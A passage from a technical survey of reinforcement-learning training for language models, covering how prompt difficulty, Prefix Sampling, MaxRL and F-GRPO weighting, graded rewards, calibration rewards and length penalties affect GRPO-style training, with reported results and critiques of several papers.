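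The exact thresholds made little difference. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with upper pass-rate limits of 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%, and final accuracy was similar. A lower limit of 12.5% worked best, while no lower limit and a limit of 37.5% were both slightly worse. Avoiding prompts the model almost never solves seems to matter more than staying close to 50%. However, the model belongs to the Qwen2.5-Math family, and Baroian and Berger found that family too insensitive to its training problems for this kind of test.

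Pilot-Commit permanently removes a prompt when all its test rollouts pass. In one experiment, this reduced the average number of rollouts per step from 33,379 to 25,676, and peak accuracy hardly changed. In a separate GRPO run, 19% of the prompts that the model fully solved in its second pass through the data were no longer fully solved in the third, so some removed prompts could still have taught the model something.

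### Restarting from part of a rollout

Prefix Sampling, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, changes the difficulty of a prompt instead of looking for a better one. The model gets a second try that starts from a prefix, the opening part of an earlier rollout. The prefix comes from a successful rollout if the group mostly failed, and from a failed rollout if the group mostly passed.

Each group contains eight rollouts. The trainer discards groups with zero or eight passes and trains as usual on the others. Groups with one or two passes also provide the start of a successful rollout as a prefix for new attempts, and groups with six or seven provide the start of a failed one. Suppose a coding agent passes once in eight attempts, and its successful rollout took 40 steps. The trainer replays the first 20 actions in the same software environment, which recreates the edited files, tool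 outputs and conversation. The current model then writes eight continuations from that point, and their pass/fail results form a new group.

The loss is computed only on the new tokens. The current model didn't choose the replayed actions, and all eight continuations begin with the same ones. If the trainer included those actions in the loss, it would assign them the advantages of the continuations that followed.

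A controller sets how much of a rollout to replay. It keeps a separate fraction for groups with one, two, six and seven passes, each starting at 50%, and tracks a moving average of the pass rates after replay. For groups that started with one pass, it replays 5 percentage points more of the successful rollout if this average falls below 47%, and 5 points less if it rises above 53%. For groups that started with six or seven passes, it does the reverse, since a longer failed prefix makes the task harder. After each change, it waits for five more results.

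Zhu and colleagues compared this with the same training recipe without replay. For each model, they measured how long Prefix Sampling took to match the baseline's best score. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from real projects, for the two larger models and AIME 2025 for the two smaller ones:

| Model | Baseline's best score | Matching score with Prefix Sampling | Training time | Speedup |
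|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.6% at step 410 | 42.2% at step 290 | 268 hours reduced to 173 | 1.55 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.4% at step 300 | 27.6% at step 170 | 133 hours reduced to 66 | 2.01 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% at step 260 | 67.9% at step 190 | 45 hours reduced to 37 | 1.23 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.5% at step 230 | 66.2% at step 140 | 50 hours reduced to 30 | 1.68 times |

Most of the speedup on coding tasks comes from needing fewer steps. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the number of steps fell by a factor of 1.76, and each step was 1.14 times as fast because the model didn't have to generate the replayed actions. The average number of mixed groups per batch of 64 rose from 26 to 37.

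The evidence is stronger for faster training than for a better final model. Only the 14-billion-parameter model beat the baseline's best score, peaking at 29.5%. The reported 5.4-point lead for the 32-billion-parameter model was measured at step 290, when the baseline was still improving. For the 32- and 4-billion-parameter models, Zhu and colleagues counted a slightly lower score as matching the baseline's best because the difference was within the variation they saw between evaluations.

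They didn't repeat the training runs with different random seeds. They evaluated each saved model eight times, which measures how much one model's score varies but not how much two training runs differ. The speedups depend heavily on when a curve crosses a particular level. Near a plateau, a one-percentage-point change can move the crossing by dozens of steps, so a second pair of runs could give quite different speedups.

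Experiments on the 4-billion-parameter model removed parts of the method. Here the number of steps is the point at which the training score peaked:

| Version | Steps | Mixed groups per batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 211 | 66.0 |
| Replay for hard and easy groups, always half of the rollout | 131 | 85.1 |
| Adjustable replay for hard groups only | 186 | 71.9 |
| Adjustable replay for hard and easy groups | 110 | 80.2 |

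Replaying a fixed half of the rollout produced most of the improvement. Adding the controller saved another 21 steps even though it produced fewer mixed groups, perhaps because those groups were more evenly split between passes and failures. With fixed replay, the average pass rate was 36% for groups that started with one pass and 65% for those that started with seven. With the controller, these averages were 46% and 52%.

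Helping the model only on hard prompts did surprisingly little. Much of the benefit seems to come from making easy prompts harder, which also gives the model practice in recovering from its own mistakes. These results again come from single runs, and the step at which a noisy curve peaks is a rough measure.

The controller keeps the average pass rate near 50%, but individual prompts can still be far from it. If every restarted prompt had a true pass rate of 50%, 71% of restarted groups would have three to five passes and fewer than 1% would have zero advantage. In the 4-billion-parameter run, 29% had three to five passes and 27% had zero advantage. This is closer to the 33% and 22% expected if pass rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A single fraction for each type of group can't suit every problem, because half of a solution may contain the key idea for one problem and only the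 routine setup for another. Even so, the restarted groups were more useful than the new groups in the baseline run, where 19% had three to five passes and 51% had zero advantage.

Starting from a prefix also changes what the model practises. If π(h) is the probability that the model writes the prefix h, and V(h) is its chance of passing from there, then the pass rate is the sum of π(h)V(h) over all prefixes of a given length. Its gradient has two parts:

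∇p = Σ V(h) ∇π(h) + Σ π(h) ∇V(h).

The part with ∇π(h) teaches the model to write better openings, and the part with ∇V(h) teaches it to finish from a given opening. Restarted groups only teach the model to finish. If the hard part of a problem is the first idea, a successful prefix already contains that idea, so only the ordinary groups can teach the model to find it.

This may matter less for the square-root equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. A common mistake there is to keep spurious roots at the end, so a prefix that stops just before checking the roots would let the model practice that check.

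### Hints from outside the model

Prefix Sampling needs at least one success and one failure in the original group. On prompt A, 85% of groups of eight have no passes, so the method has no successful rollout to replay in those groups. Hint methods avoid this problem by using help from outside the group.

Zhu and colleagues describe several of these methods. POPE and PrefixRL (both 2026) start the model from part of a correct solution from an expert, another model or an earlier run, and train only on the continuation. SEELE (2025) adjusts the hints to balance passes and failures. It draws on item response theory, a statistical method test designers use to predict the chance of a correct answer from a student's ability and a question's difficulty. Self-Hinting (2026) has the model generate its own hints.

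Of the hint-based methods, SEELE has the aim closest to that of Prefix Sampling. Like the others, it can make hard problems easier but does not make easy problems harder. These methods also supply only text, which is enough for a mathematics problem. A coding agent also needs its files and tools to be in the right state, so Prefix Sampling reruns the saved actions.

Outside help requires someone to obtain correct solutions, and those solutions may use steps that the model would rarely write itself. The model must also eventually solve the problem without the hint, and a high pass rate with half the solution in view doesn't show that it can. Zhu and colleagues didn't test Prefix Sampling against any hint method, arguing that the comparison would be uneven because the methods use different data and amounts of computation. Their results therefore show that it improves on training without replay,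 but not whether it improves on training with hints.

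## When harder prompts teach more than medium ones

Most methods for choosing prompts aim for pass rates near 50%. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) found instead that models improved most when trained on the problems they failed most often.

### The hardest tenth of a dataset

Pikus and his co-authors asked which problems a developer should choose with a budget for only 10% of a training set. Before training, the model attempted each problem several times: five for GSM8K, and ten for a puzzle that tracks seven objects through a series of swaps. They then formed four subsets of equal size, with the lowest pass rates, the highest, those closest to the median, and a random selection. GRPO trained a separate copy of the model on each subset for 1,000 steps, with one problem and eight rollouts per step. The table gives the gain in accuracy on new problems, in percentage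 points:

| Task | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Swaps | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Swaps | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Swaps | Phi-4 (14B) | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

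The hard subset gave the best results every time, but on GSM8K it beat a random selection by only 1.0 to 4.7 points. The abstract mentions gains of up to 47%, but the largest gain in the paper's tables is 40.3 points.

Pikus and colleagues explain the result by counting mixed groups, which contain both passes and failures. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34.1% of groups from the hard subset were mixed, compared with 24.5% from the medium subset and 3.7% from the easy one. Across all models and subsets, gains were generally larger when more groups were mixed (R² = 0.66).

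This explanation fits the 50% rule better than the paper's title does. "Medium" here means close to the dataset's median pass rate, which can be far from 50%. A prompt whose pass rate stayed at 50% would give a mixed group of eight 99% of the time, so the medium subset must have had pass rates near 0% or 100% for most of the run.

The hard subset also didn't produce a larger gain per mixed group. Qwen3-4B gained 34.2 points from about 341 mixed groups on the hard subset and 26.7 points from about 245 on the medium subset, so the medium subset's gain per group was slightly larger. On the random subset, it gained 29.5 points from only 190. Gains usually slow as accuracy rises, which lowers the gain per group for the subsets with the most mixed groups, but these figures give no sign that a mixed group from a hard problem is worth more.

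Another experiment divided problems at a starting pass rate of 25%. On GSM8K, three models scored 84% to 92% after training on the problems below that rate, and 68% to 78% after training on the same number of problems above it. They scored only 77% to 85% after training on all 1,000 problems, perhaps because the easier ones used up steps without producing an update.

The starting scores make the GSM8K results harder to interpret. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points, so it started at 60.6% or lower, which is low for this benchmark. As with the low starting score in Nie and colleagues' runs, many of the early failures may have been unfinished or badly formatted answers. If so, some of the "hard" problems would be ones that tended to trigger these errors, and training on them would quickly correct the errors.

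Other results come from very little data. The swaps task had 125 training problems, so each subset had about 12. Pikus and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on 15 AIME problems, with eight attempts at each. It solved five before training, six after training on the hard subset and four after training on the medium one. A gain of one problem is too small to support their claim that hard examples generalise better.

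### Signal per step and gain per run

A prompt's pass rate changes during training, so the prompt with the strongest signal at the start may not give the most over a whole run. Suppose that practice on the rest of the dataset raises the log-odds of prompts A and B at the same steady rate. The table follows both prompts, with groups of eight:

| Rise in log-odds | A's pass rate | A's mixed groups | B's pass rate | B's mixed groups |
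|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 15% | 50% | 99% |
| 2 | 13% | 67% | 88% | 64% |
| 4 | 53% | 99% | 98% | 14% |
| 6 | 89% | 60% | 99.8% | 2% |
| 8 | 98% | 12% | 99.97% | 0.3% |

B begins with far more mixed groups, but its pass rate soon rises out of the productive range as A's rises into it. Over the whole path, 61% of A's groups are mixed, compared with 32% of B's. Their total numbers of mixed groups are equal when A's pass rate reaches 50% and B's reaches 98%. A run that ends before then gets more from B, while a longer one gets more from A. A also has more room to improve, since its pass rate can rise by 98 points and B's by only 50.

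This depends on A improving through practice on other problems. Suppose instead that each prompt's pass rate improves only through its own updates, under Dr. GRPO and with log-odds that are equally easy to move. A then rises only from 2% to 2.7% in the time B takes to rise from 50% to 90%. A hard prompt is worth training on if something else, such as practice on other problems, will raise its pass rate enough for it to give a strong training signal.

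That must have happened in the GSM8K runs of Pikus and colleagues. Each subset had about 747 problems and each run had 1,000 steps, so the model saw each problem only once or twice. Any rise in a problem's pass rate before the model first saw it came from training on other problems.

Medium prompts lose some of their signal in practice. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) reports that on a medium-difficulty dataset, the share of mixed groups under GRPO fell from about 60% to about 40% by the end of training. Even so, medium-difficulty data gave better results in that paper than easier or harder data.

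An update can raise the pass rate on its own prompt by teaching something specific to that prompt, or it can teach a method that also works on new problems. Neither the number of mixed groups nor the length of the gradient is enough to tell which it did.

### One step harder, and several steps too hard

Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tested whether a model should move on to harder problems as it improves in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*. They divided GSM8K problems into five bands by pass rate, which they remeasured with the current model during training. One version trained only on the third, medium band, while the other started with the easiest band and moved up through all five.

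Over three runs per version, training only on medium problems averaged 64.5% accuracy. The staged version reached 65.9% in the fourth band, then fell to 64.1% in the fifth. The 1.4-point gain equals about 19 of the 1,319 test questions. It may not come from the harder problems alone, because the staged model had also practised on two easier bands.

Li and colleagues also tracked 1,495 problems through a training run, with 32 attempts at each problem per checkpoint. The overall ranking by difficulty stayed fairly stable, but many problems moved between bands, and some moved back. A fixed list of "medium" problems therefore goes out of date even if the order of difficulty hardly changes.

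In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, medium problems gave the largest gains, and hard problems, which the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, gave the smallest. Gradually widening the training set from problems solved within two attempts to problems solved within eight almost always improved performance. Problems the model rarely solved were useful, but those it hadn't solved at all had erratic effects.

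These results are compatible with the advantage Pikus and colleagues found for hard problems, because the hard subset in that study still produced a mixed group in about a third of steps. However, some of the contrary evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Math models, which Baroian and Berger found too insensitive to the choice of training problems for this kind of comparison.

Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on MATH, whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Leaving Levels 4 and 5 out of training raised overall accuracy from 18.7% to 21.5% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.6% to 38.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 3-billion-parameter model scored about 47% either way. Training without the harder levels took about 45% as many steps.

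The 1.5-billion-parameter model even scored higher on Level 5 problems when it hadn't trained on them (14.9% versus 12.5%). Training on a random subset the same size as Levels 1 to 3 gave worse results than training on the full dataset, so the improvement didn't come from using fewer problems. Yadav and colleagues conclude that small models lack the capacity to learn from hard problems. But their larger models often ran out of tokens before answering, so the length limit may have made these problems harder than they needed to be. MATH levels are also fixed labels, and different models can have quite different pass rates on the same level.

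### Giving rare passes more weight

A trainer can also keep every prompt and change how much each pass counts. One way is to train for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its gradient is

k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. A pass matters for this objective only if all the other attempts fail. With k = 8, the ordinary gradient is multiplied by 6.9 on prompt A, by 1/16 on prompt B, and by less than one millionth on prompt C.

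Another option is to maximise log p, as ordinary supervised training does. The gradient is then ∇p/p, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by 50 on A and 2 on B. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is a mixture of all the pass@k objectives. If the gradient of pass@k has a weight of 1/k, the sum is

(1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) ∇p = ∇p/p.

A finite group can't estimate the whole series, but the paper's method, MaxRL, covers the first G − 1 terms with a group of size G. In code, it differs from GRPO only in dividing the centred rewards by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. If one of eight attempts passes, the pass gets an advantage of +7 and each failure gets −1. If seven pass, each pass gets +0.14 and the failure gets −1.

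Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) make a milder change in *F-GRPO*. They multiply a group's GRPO advantages by (1 − k/G)^γ, where k is now the number of passes in the group. With γ = 0.5, which they chose in most experiments, a group with one pass in eight keeps 94% of its usual weight and a group with seven keeps 35%.

The next table compares these rules on the three prompts, assuming their log-odds are equally easy to move. The GRPO and F-GRPO rows are for large groups.

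| Rule | Factor on ∇p | Average update on A, relative to B | Average update on C, relative to B | Pass rate with the largest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 50% |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 0.28 | 0.60 | 50% |
| F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | 1/√p | 0.39 | 0.27 | 33% |
| MaxRL, 16 rollouts | (1 − (1 − p)^15)/p | 0.51 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Pass@8 | 8(1 − p)^7 | 8.7 | below 0.001 | 11% |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 1.96 | 0.20 | towards 0% |

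A larger weight can make a group less reliable because it increases the noise as well as the signal. Under MaxRL, a group of eight with one pass has 1.75 times the signal of a group with four passes but about 2.6 times the noise, assuming, as before, that every rollout's score is equally noisy. MaxRL gives the most weight to the groups with the least evidence about what a successful rollout looks like, so it should benefit more than GRPO from larger groups.

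### What the weighting achieved

On GSM8K, MaxRL improved more slowly than GRPO and RLOO (which is Dr. GRPO apart from a constant factor) but reached a higher peak in single-attempt accuracy. The model had 360 million parameters and trained for up to 50 passes through the dataset. GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them at about 30.

The contrast was greater on a maze task with a million different training mazes. MaxRL with four rollouts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. The model had three million parameters, so this may be weak evidence about large language models.

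The paper also reports results for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct solutions, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's success rate. During training, it also found at least one correct answer to more of the problems than GRPO did, as expected from giving rare passes more weight.

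*F-GRPO* reports average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Rollouts per prompt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

GRPO made the model much more likely to succeed on one attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Plyusov and colleagues attribute this partly to uncommon correct solutions that don't appear in a group. Suppose half of the rollouts on prompt B pass, and 2% of all rollouts pass by an unusual method. A group of eight has an 84% chance of containing both passes and failures but no rollout that passes by the unusual method. The update then reinforces the common solutions, which can make the unusual one less likely. The chance is lower for groups of two (48%),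 because half of them produce no update, and for groups of 32 (52%), because more of them include the unusual method.

F-GRPO prevented almost all of the loss in pass@256 without extra rollouts. But lowering GRPO's learning rate to match F-GRPO's average advantage size recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points, so most of this gain may come from smaller updates. The evidence for the weighting is stronger on benchmarks outside mathematics, where pass@256 was 55.9% with GRPO, 57.9% with the lower learning rate and 63.3% with F-GRPO. Across three models and three training algorithms, adding the weighting raised mathematics pass@256 in all nine comparisons, by an average of 3.9 points.

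Two other papers found less benefit. *ANCORA* (2026) found no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, although its early runs weren't a controlled comparison. *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided by the number of passes, which is MaxRL's rule apart from a constant. In its ablation, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 77.4% to 82.2% but lowered it on the harder AIME 2024 from 35.4% to 28.8%. The reward also favoured short answers, and the model trained with this rule wrote much less, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

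### Where hard prompts stop helping

No weighting can help if every rollout fails. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) sampled 64 rollouts from a 7-billion-parameter model for each of 5,586 MATH problems at Levels 3 to 5, and all 64 failed on 595 of the problems. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) concludes that the scarcity of correct rollouts is what limits learning on hard questions. Hints or partial solutions can help the model produce correct rollouts on such problems.

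Hard problems can also take longer to attempt. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,400 problems at each of three difficulty levels. With 16 rollouts per problem, training took 17.5 hours on hard problems, 16.6 on medium and 16.4 on easy. The difference is small but would probably grow if the model could write much longer solutions.

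A more serious problem is that a rare pass may be a lucky guess. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, one hard geometry problem required several steps of reasoning about angles, but the model wrote only the answer, 40, and the verifier passed it. In a group with seven failures, GRPO would give that guess an advantage of +2.65, and MaxRL would give it +7.

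The same paper tested training on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each difficulty level. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems also helped, but many caused sharp drops in accuracy, sometimes to below its level before training. In a representative hard case, the model eventually earned a high reward, but only after moving much further from its starting point than on easier problems. A normal dataset would dilute the effect of any one harmful problem.

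Verifier errors add to the danger. On prompts as hard as A, false passes can outnumber genuine ones, and any rule that gives extra weight to rare passes also gives it to the false ones.

### The cost of dropping easy prompts

A model that trains only on hard prompts could lose skills it already has, and the loss would no longer show up in the training data. Few studies have measured this directly. Some of the lapses on solved prompts in Kim and colleagues' GRPO run could be due to chance, because a model with a constant 98% pass rate on a prompt fails at least once in 15% of groups of eight attempts.

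*From Absolute to Relative* suggests that very easy and very hard prompts weakly protect against forgetting trivial cases. Some indirect evidence supports keeping easy prompts. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, easy and medium problems together beat every other subset, including medium problems alone. But Pikus and colleagues got their best GSM8K results without any easy problems. Their overall scores could hide losses on the easiest test questions if larger gains elsewhere outweighed them.

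Reducing the weight of easy prompts is safer than removing them, because a prompt automatically regains weight if the model begins to fail it. F-GRPO preserved or improved single-attempt accuracy on mathematics in all nine comparisons.

### The 85% rule

The best success rate also depends on the kind of learner. Wilson and colleagues (2019) derived an "85% rule" for learning to make two-way choices, such as whether a noisy pattern of dots is drifting left or right. The trainer controls the strength of the pattern, Δ, and the learner improves its precision, β. The probability of a correct choice is Φ(βΔ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

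Accuracy rises with precision at a rate of Δφ(βΔ), where φ is the normal density. This rate is highest when βΔ = 1, which gives an accuracy of Φ(1), or about 84%. At 50% accuracy, the pattern has no strength, so the learner is only guessing and greater precision can't help. A language model with a 50% pass rate on a mathematics problem is doing more than guessing, because random guesses would almost never pass. Its correct rollouts usually use a method worth reinforcing.

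## What graded and continuous rewards change

If a program is checked with ten tests, an all-or-nothing verifier gives a reward of 1 only if all ten pass. A graded reward could instead be the fraction of tests passed, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. That makes 11 possible rewards, so each one can carry up to log2 11 ≈ 3.46 bits instead of 1.

### Bits about what?

The reward reaches 3.46 bits only if all 11 scores are equally common. Suppose a model's programs always pass nine of the tests and pass the tenth half the time. The score is then 0.9 or 1.0, and its entropy is 1 bit, the same as for the all-or-nothing verdict. Test suites often consist mostly of easy tests. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as easy if over 80% of a model's programs pass it. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a set of programming problems, more than 90% of the tests were already easy for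 Qwen3-8B before training.

A reward can also have higher entropy without being more informative. Suppose a prompt has a 50% pass rate, and the trainer tosses a coin for each rollout and adds 1 to the reward for heads. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 occur 25%, 50% and 25% of the time, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.5. But a reward of 1 could now mean a pass with tails or a failure with heads. The coin accounts for 1 bit of the entropy, so the reward gives only 0.5 bits of information about whether the rollout passed.

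A reward's usefulness depends on its mutual information with the quality that the developers want. The fraction of tests passed contains all the information in a pass/fail reward, because it equals 1 only when every test passes. The extra information distinguishes between failing programs, which helps the model learn to write correct programs only if higher-scoring failures are closer to being correct.

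### Less variance, and sometimes less luck

A graded reward usually varies less than a pass/fail reward. According to the Bhatia–Davis inequality, a reward R between 0 and 1 with mean μ satisfies

Var(R) ≤ μ(1 − μ).

Among rewards between 0 and 1 with the same mean, a pass/fail reward has the largest variance. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 can't make it larger, so a reward R with mean μ has E[R²] ≤ μ, and its variance, E[R²] − μ², is at most μ − μ². The variance reaches this maximum only if R is always 0 or 1. If half of a model's programs score 0.4 and half score 0.6, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a pass/fail reward with the same mean.

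Lowering the variance can still help if it removes random noise from the reward. Suppose half of a model's programs pass eight of ten tests and the other half pass two. A verifier runs one test at random and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The better programs pass 80% of the time and the worse ones 20%, so the variance of the reward is 0.25. If the trainer instead rewards each program with its chance of passing, 0.8 or 0.2, the variance falls to 0.09, because the other 0.16 came from the random choice of test. The average gap in reward between the two kinds of program is 0.6 either way, so the average policy gradient is the same.

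In groups with four programs of each kind, the worse kind gets at least as many passes on the random check as the better kind about 6% of the time. Scoring each program by its chance of passing always ranks the two kinds correctly.

Running all ten tests gives this chance exactly, because the fraction passed is the chance of passing a randomly chosen test. The chance of passing all ten is a different quantity, and it is zero for both kinds of program. Rewarding the fraction passed instead of a pass on all ten therefore changes the goal as well as the noise, whereas replacing a verdict with its expected value only reduces the noise.

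### How GRPO enlarges small differences

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose seven rollouts score 0.50 and one scores 0.51. The mean is 0.50125 and the standard deviation is 0.0033, which gives the same advantages as seven failures and one pass:

| Rewards | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|
| One 1, seven 0 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.875 and −0.125 |
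| One 0.51, seven 0.50 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.00875 and −0.00125 |

Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 shrinks the advantages in the second row by only 3%.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) states the general rule that when a group contains only two reward values, the advantages depend only on how many rollouts received each. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. For the same reason, Bay and Yearick's identity, in which the weight of a GRPO update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, holds for rewards of 0 and 1 but not in general. In the group with one 0.51, the standard deviation is 0.0033, but the weight is still 0.331.

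This matters most when a developer adds a small term for length or style. If all eight answers are correct, they get the same correctness reward, so the small term determines the whole update. If one of them earns an extra 0.01 for style, its advantage exceeds the others' by 3.02. In a group with four passes and four failures, the same 0.01 makes a difference of only about 0.02 between passing answers, so the style term is about 150 times as strong in the all-pass group.

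Reducing the term's weight doesn't help, because the weight cancels. *APR* (2026), which penalises text a model writes after reaching its answer, found this problem in groups of correct but wordy answers and used DAPO's dynamic sampling to drop those groups. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for groups in which every response matches the majority answer. That answer may be wrong, so the extra term can train the model on style while it repeats a mistake.

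Easy prompts produce most of the all-pass groups, so they become the main source of pressure on length and style. This helps if the aim is shorter answers, because the model can already solve these prompts and can improve only by being more concise.

Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies errors in the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a learned reward as true quality plus random noise. If eight answers are almost equally good, most of the difference between their scores is noise, and the division turns it into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. Removing the division improved results with learned rewards but made little difference on mathematics problems with accurate pass/fail rewards.

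### Rewards for honest confidence

A calibration reward teaches a model to state how likely it is to be right. One standard choice is based on the Brier score:

R = 1 − (q − y)²,

where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², which is highest when q = p.

GRPO's division can reverse this incentive. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half the rollouts in a group say 80% while the other half say 100%:

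| Outcome | Chance | Reward for saying 80% | Reward for saying 100% | GRPO advantage for 80% | GRPO advantage for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 80% | 0.96 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| It doesn't happen | 20% | 0.36 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | – | 0.84 | 0.80 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The honest forecast gets a higher reward on average, but GRPO pushes the model towards forecasting 100%. The honest forecast usually scores slightly lower than the 100% forecast and occasionally scores much higher, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the small and large differences count equally. Without that division, the average advantage would be +0.02 for the honest forecast and −0.02 for the 100% forecast.

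*Honesty Is a Race* credits Bereket and Leskovec (2025) with finding that dividing by the group's standard deviation makes GRPO overconfident about chance outcomes. It describes a similar problem with rewards for declining to answer. If a successful attempt earns only slightly more reward than declining, a group in which every attempt succeeds still pushes the model strongly towards attempting. It cites He et al. (2026), who therefore subtract the mean without dividing.

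For calibration, the most useful prompts are those where the model's stated confidence, q, is furthest from its true chance of being right, p, whatever the pass rate. If a model claims 90% confidence on prompt A, which it passes 2% of the time, the penalty (q − p)² is 0.77. If it claims 50% on prompt B, which it passes half the time, the penalty is zero.

### Length penalties that damaged accuracy

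A plain correctness reward is the same for a correct answer of 50 tokens as for one of 2,000, so developers often add a length penalty. The penalty can give a correct answer a negative advantage. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three of six answers are correct, and the penalty reduces their rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest correct answer falls from +1 to about −0.2, so training makes that answer less likely.

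*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that when most answers are correct, it is hard to avoid a length penalty giving some correct answers a negative advantage. If 15 of 16 answers pass, the mean reward before penalties is 0.9375, so each pass is only 0.0625 above the mean. A correct answer then gets a negative advantage if its penalty exceeds the group's average penalty by more than 0.0625.

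Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested how much such penalties damage training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with 16 rollouts per problem and gave short correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3. Some runs also had a length term for wrong answers. The untrained model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens:

| Weight of the length term for wrong answers | Accuracy after 600 steps | Accuracy after 1,200 steps | Tokens after 1,200 steps |
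|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.0% | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 80.6% | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 76.0% | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 83.8% | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 87.6% | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that any length term for wrong answers leads to collapse. They argue that the advantages grow without limit in a group where every answer is wrong and the lengths are nearly equal. But in a group of 16, no advantage can exceed √15 ≈ 3.87. Instead, the effect of each extra token on the advantage grows without limit.

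The experiment is also weak evidence for the paper's conclusion. One of the two runs without the term collapsed too. The paper's formula penalizes short wrong answers most, but its explanation depends on long wrong answers being penalized most. If the runs used that formula, the pressure towards short answers must have come from the bonus for short correct answers, which all five runs had.

Bian and colleagues tested the treatment of long correct answers. Their method, ExpThink, records the shortest correct solution so far for each problem. A correct answer no more than 10% longer gets a reward of 1, and longer correct answers get a smaller reward. The table shows how the size of that smaller reward affected a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

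| Reward for a long correct answer | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Tokens on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.9% | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0 | 7.9% | 43.6% | 314 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 84.8% | 2,343 |

When long correct answers got a reward of 0, they earned no more than wrong ones, and the model learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong. The reward itself caused this collapse, not GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which ExpThink doesn't use.

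The balance between accuracy and brevity also depends on difficulty. A short correct answer gets most of its advantage from being correct on hard problems, and from being short on easy ones, where nearly every answer is correct. ExpThink uses this to teach brevity mainly on problems the model already solves.

### Paying for the fraction of tests passed

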